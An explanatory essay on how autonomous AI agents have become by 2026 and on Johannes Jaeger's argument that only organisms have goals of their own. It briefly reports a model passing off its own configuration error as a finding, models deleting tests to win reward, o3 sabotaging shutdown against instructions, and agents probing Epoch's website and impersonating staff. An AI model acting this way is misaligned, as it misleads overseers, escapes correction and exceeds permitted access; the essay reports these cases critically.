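AI agents can work unsupervised for longest when a program can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but journal proofs skip many steps that an expert can fill in, and a proof checker requires all of them. According to Anthropic's "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (November 2026), dozens of agents wrote the formal proof in 11 days under a single researcher. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Fable 5.2 has since redone the proof in 30 hours.

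The checker does a lot to make this possible. Even rare mistakes add up over a long task, but if a checker catches each one immediately, the agent can retry that step. A checker also lets agents share work safely, because one agent can use a lemma that another has proved without trusting that agent.

Programming offers similar feedback. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, agents have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one attempt ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model at the time, solved 56% of the tasks, the hardest of which would take an engineer weeks or months.

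These are remarkable feats of execution, but people chose the theorem and the programs. They also knew in advance what success would look like.

### How much research does Claude lead?

Research at an AI company provides less reliable feedback, because an experiment can run perfectly and still be a waste of time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The estimate might give Claude too much credit, because it rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Epoch AI has found that models prefer their own output to better work by people.

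The share of work that Claude leads is also different from its share of progress. If staff continued their 100 projects and Claude led 35 new ones that nobody would otherwise have done, its share of the work would be 35/135, or 26%. The company would do more research, but the new projects might add little that was important.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an estimate by METR, an outside evaluator, that AI abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on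 trust.

The goals Claude sets when it leads a project, such as which experiment to run next, are subgoals. It chooses them because they help with an aim that Anthropic supplied.

### Can AI replace Epoch AI's staff?

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. In the first full round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks. These ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task, so 65% is not the share of tasks completed.

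The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics, while a human designer made a simple one.

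In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of general ability. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

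The agents' preference for their own output may help explain why they relied on first attempts. An agent that wrongly judges its first draft to be excellent has no reason to write a second, even if it has time left. If this explanation is right, running agents for longer won't help much on such work until they get better at judging it.

No model met the standard, partly because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that work. The best score also rose from 65% to 82% in under a month, which would be very fast progress if the two rounds are comparable.

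### Why Jaeger thinks only organisms have goals

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at the University of Vienna, argues that a program can't be an agent in the full sense because it can't have goals of its own. A perfect score on Epoch's tasks wouldn't answer this objection. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases the argument on autopoiesis, or self-making, a concept that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s.

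A living cell makes the parts that keep it alive. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats. Conditions inside the cell allow these to fold and assemble into working parts, including a membrane with channels and pumps. The membrane lets in nutrients and expels waste, which maintains those conditions and supplies the metabolism. If any of these processes stops for long, the others stop too.

Jaeger infers that a cell's first goal is to go on existing. Nobody gave it this goal; it follows from the kind of thing a cell is. Other goals, such as swimming towards sugar, serve that one. In his view, having goals doesn't take thought or intention, so even a bacterium has them.

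A program, by contrast, gets its objective, its data and the computer it runs on from people. Jaeger accepts that a program may choose among tasks without anyone intervening, but says it always acts on someone's behalf. He thinks this is easy to miss in a language model because its task is so broad. His definition of general intelligence includes setting goals, so he concludes that present methods are extremely unlikely to produce AGI. He predicts that if AGI ever arrives, it will come "out of a biological laboratory".

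Jaeger adds the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone can state every option and outcome in advance. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and the problem itself may be unclear. Someone deciding whether to move abroad, for example, cannot list every option. Jaeger believes that organisms live in a large world and that algorithms are confined to small ones, however much data they contain.

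### From staying alive to packing lunch

Even if survival is an organism's first goal, animals do many things that don't keep them alive at that moment. Allostasis, a term that Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced in 1988, partly explains why. Homeostasis corrects a problem after it appears, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. Allostasis acts on a prediction, like someone who checks the forecast and turns on the heating beforehand. For example, a thirsty person stops feeling thirsty soon after drinking, long before most of the water has reached the blood, because the brain predicts the water's effect.

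Prediction creates new goals. Someone who packs a lunch after a big breakfast isn't hungry but expects to be, and so has a temporary goal that serves a later need. Over a lifetime, such goals can move far from the original need. Pezzulo and Levin illustrate this with cooking, where flour and milk make a dough, the dough becomes bread, and the bread becomes crumbs for another dish, so each invention makes more inventions possible. They point out that this is still recombination within a familiar set of problems, and that life also creates new problems, as when animals moved from the sea to the land.

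Engineers can copy the basic mechanism. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed rewarding an agent for bringing its internal state closer to a set of targets. For an agent that needs water and energy, a simple version is:

drive = √[(target water − water)² + (target energy − energy)²]

reward = drive before an action − drive after it

Suppose both targets are 10, and the agent has 4 units of water and 9 of energy, so its drive is 6.08. Drinking 3 units lowers the drive to 3.16 and earns a reward of 2.92. Eating 3 units instead takes energy past its target and earns −0.24. When the agent has plenty of water but little energy, eating becomes the better choice, and no one has to tell the agent to change its goal. In one simulation, an agent of this kind learned to raise its temperature when a cue signalled that a drug would soon lower it, as rats do.

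Jaeger could fairly object that Keramati and Gutkin wrote the targets, and that nothing happens to the program if its "water" runs out. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 building robots with soft, easily damaged bodies, so that their needs would be real. That would answer part of the objection, but such robots still wouldn't make their own parts.

### Does solving problems require goals of one's own?

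People chose the mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026, but that doesn't make the solutions less correct. People also solve problems that teachers and employers give them. Jaeger includes goal-setting in his definition of general intelligence, so these systems don't qualify, but the definition doesn't predict how well a system without its own goals will perform. Bacteria have their own goals and can't prove theorems, so having such goals clearly isn't enough to solve these problems either.

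A better argument for Jaeger's side is that most real problems are poorly defined at first. Someone has to decide what matters before there is a clear problem to solve, and perhaps only a creature with something at stake can do this well. The weaknesses that METR and Epoch found in models' judgement fit this idea. But models may also have these weaknesses because nobody has a quick and reliable way to grade judgement, so they have had less training in it.

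The two explanations make different predictions. If models learn good judgement from human-graded examples, without anything resembling self-maintenance, then lacking their own goals wasn't what held them back. If their judgement stays poor for years while their mathematics and coding keep improving, Jaeger's explanation will look better. Fable 5.2's higher score on Epoch's tasks supports the other explanation, but only weakly, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored no better than its predecessor had in October.

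Self-set goals may matter more for open-ended work, which has to continue after the original problem is solved. Even there, a person can give a system a broad instruction to find interesting problems, and rewards for curiosity work in much the same way.

In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) makes the related complaint that scaling has shifted human decisions instead of removing them. Building and operating a leading model takes far more people now than a narrow program did in 2016, and they still choose its data, rewards and tests. But the number of human decisions per task would be a fairer measure, because one model may do millions of different jobs that might each once have needed a separate program, and the Fermat project needed only one researcher to direct it.

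### The uses of a screwdriver

Jaeger has another argument that doesn't start from self-making. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), which he wrote with Andrea Roli and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, claims that nobody can list in advance all the uses a thing might have. A screwdriver, Kauffman's usual example, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses depend on what else is around and what someone needs, and both keep changing. Nobody can deduce one use from another either, since the fact that a screwdriver turns screws doesn't imply that it will hold a door. The paper concludes that an algorithm, which works within a fixed set of categories, can't discover truly new uses as organisms do.

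In one sense, though, a program can list the uses by printing every possible text in order of length. Any use a person could put into words would appear somewhere in the list. But the program can't mark in advance which texts describe something that works. So the difficulty is in evaluation, which a system can address if it can try things out.

Language models don't begin with a designer's list of uses either. They learn from descriptions of an enormous number of uses, including odd ones, and can combine them. When researchers asked the robot model RT-2 which of several objects could serve as an improvised hammer, it chose a rock. This is a small example, since people have hammered with rocks for millions of years, but nobody had programmed the model to treat a rock as a kind of hammer.

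Roli and colleagues could reply that a really new use may depend on a feature that no text describes and no sensor detects. But people's senses are limited too, and they get round this by building instruments. An agent with tools could do the same. People also find new uses without having a complete list of them, so the lack of a list can't by itself stop machines. The argument also needs the premise that organisms recognise useful things in a way no algorithm can match. Roli and colleagues think organisms do so because things matter to them, so the dispute returns to whether an organism's goals are special.

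### Evolution, breeding and training

Organisms didn't choose their basic goals either. Natural selection removed animals that didn't look for food, much as training weakens tendencies that earn little reward. Unlike evolution, a developer has a purpose in mind, but a goal can belong to an animal even if someone else deliberately put it there. People bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, and few would deny that a sheepdog wants to herd.

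Jaeger could answer that a sheepdog still makes and maintains its own body, whatever its breeders wanted. That's true, but it shifts the argument from who set the goal to what the system is made of. Self-making may be a good way to distinguish living from nonliving things, but we would need a separate argument for why it should affect which problems a system can solve.

One candidate is that the world corrects an organism's goals. An animal that pursues the wrong thing for long enough dies, while a model can keep pursuing a reward that no longer matches the intended task, for instance by deleting a test it was supposed to pass. This is a real weakness of training, though evolution has a milder version of it, since moths circle lamps and people eat too much sugar.

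Jaeger also maintains that machines have no drive to preserve themselves. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable machine could acquire one without anyone intending it, because a machine that is switched off can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Palisade Research tested something like this in 2025 by giving models a series of simple mathematics problems and warning them that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow it.

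The most likely explanation is that training had rewarded o3 for finishing tasks, not that it wanted to live, so this isn't autopoiesis. But the model still acquired a goal that nobody meant to give it. Even if Jaeger is right that a program's goals always come from outside, people may not know which goals they are giving it.

### Would anyone want a machine with its own goals?

For a company that sells agents, an agent with its own goals would mostly be a defect. Customers want an agent to do their work and stop when they tell it to. Agents already cause trouble while working on other people's tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises three incidents in October 2026 in which agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They didn't reach any private data. An agent that put its own survival first, as Jaeger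 says every organism does, would be harder to control.

Developers therefore have good reason to train such goals out of their models. Because they are trying to prevent autonomy in goals, the behaviour of commercial models is poor evidence about whether scaling could produce it. For someone who wants an open-ended machine, it is also safer to give the machine a broad aim, let it choose the problems, and keep the ability to change the aim or switch the machine off than to copy the bacterium.
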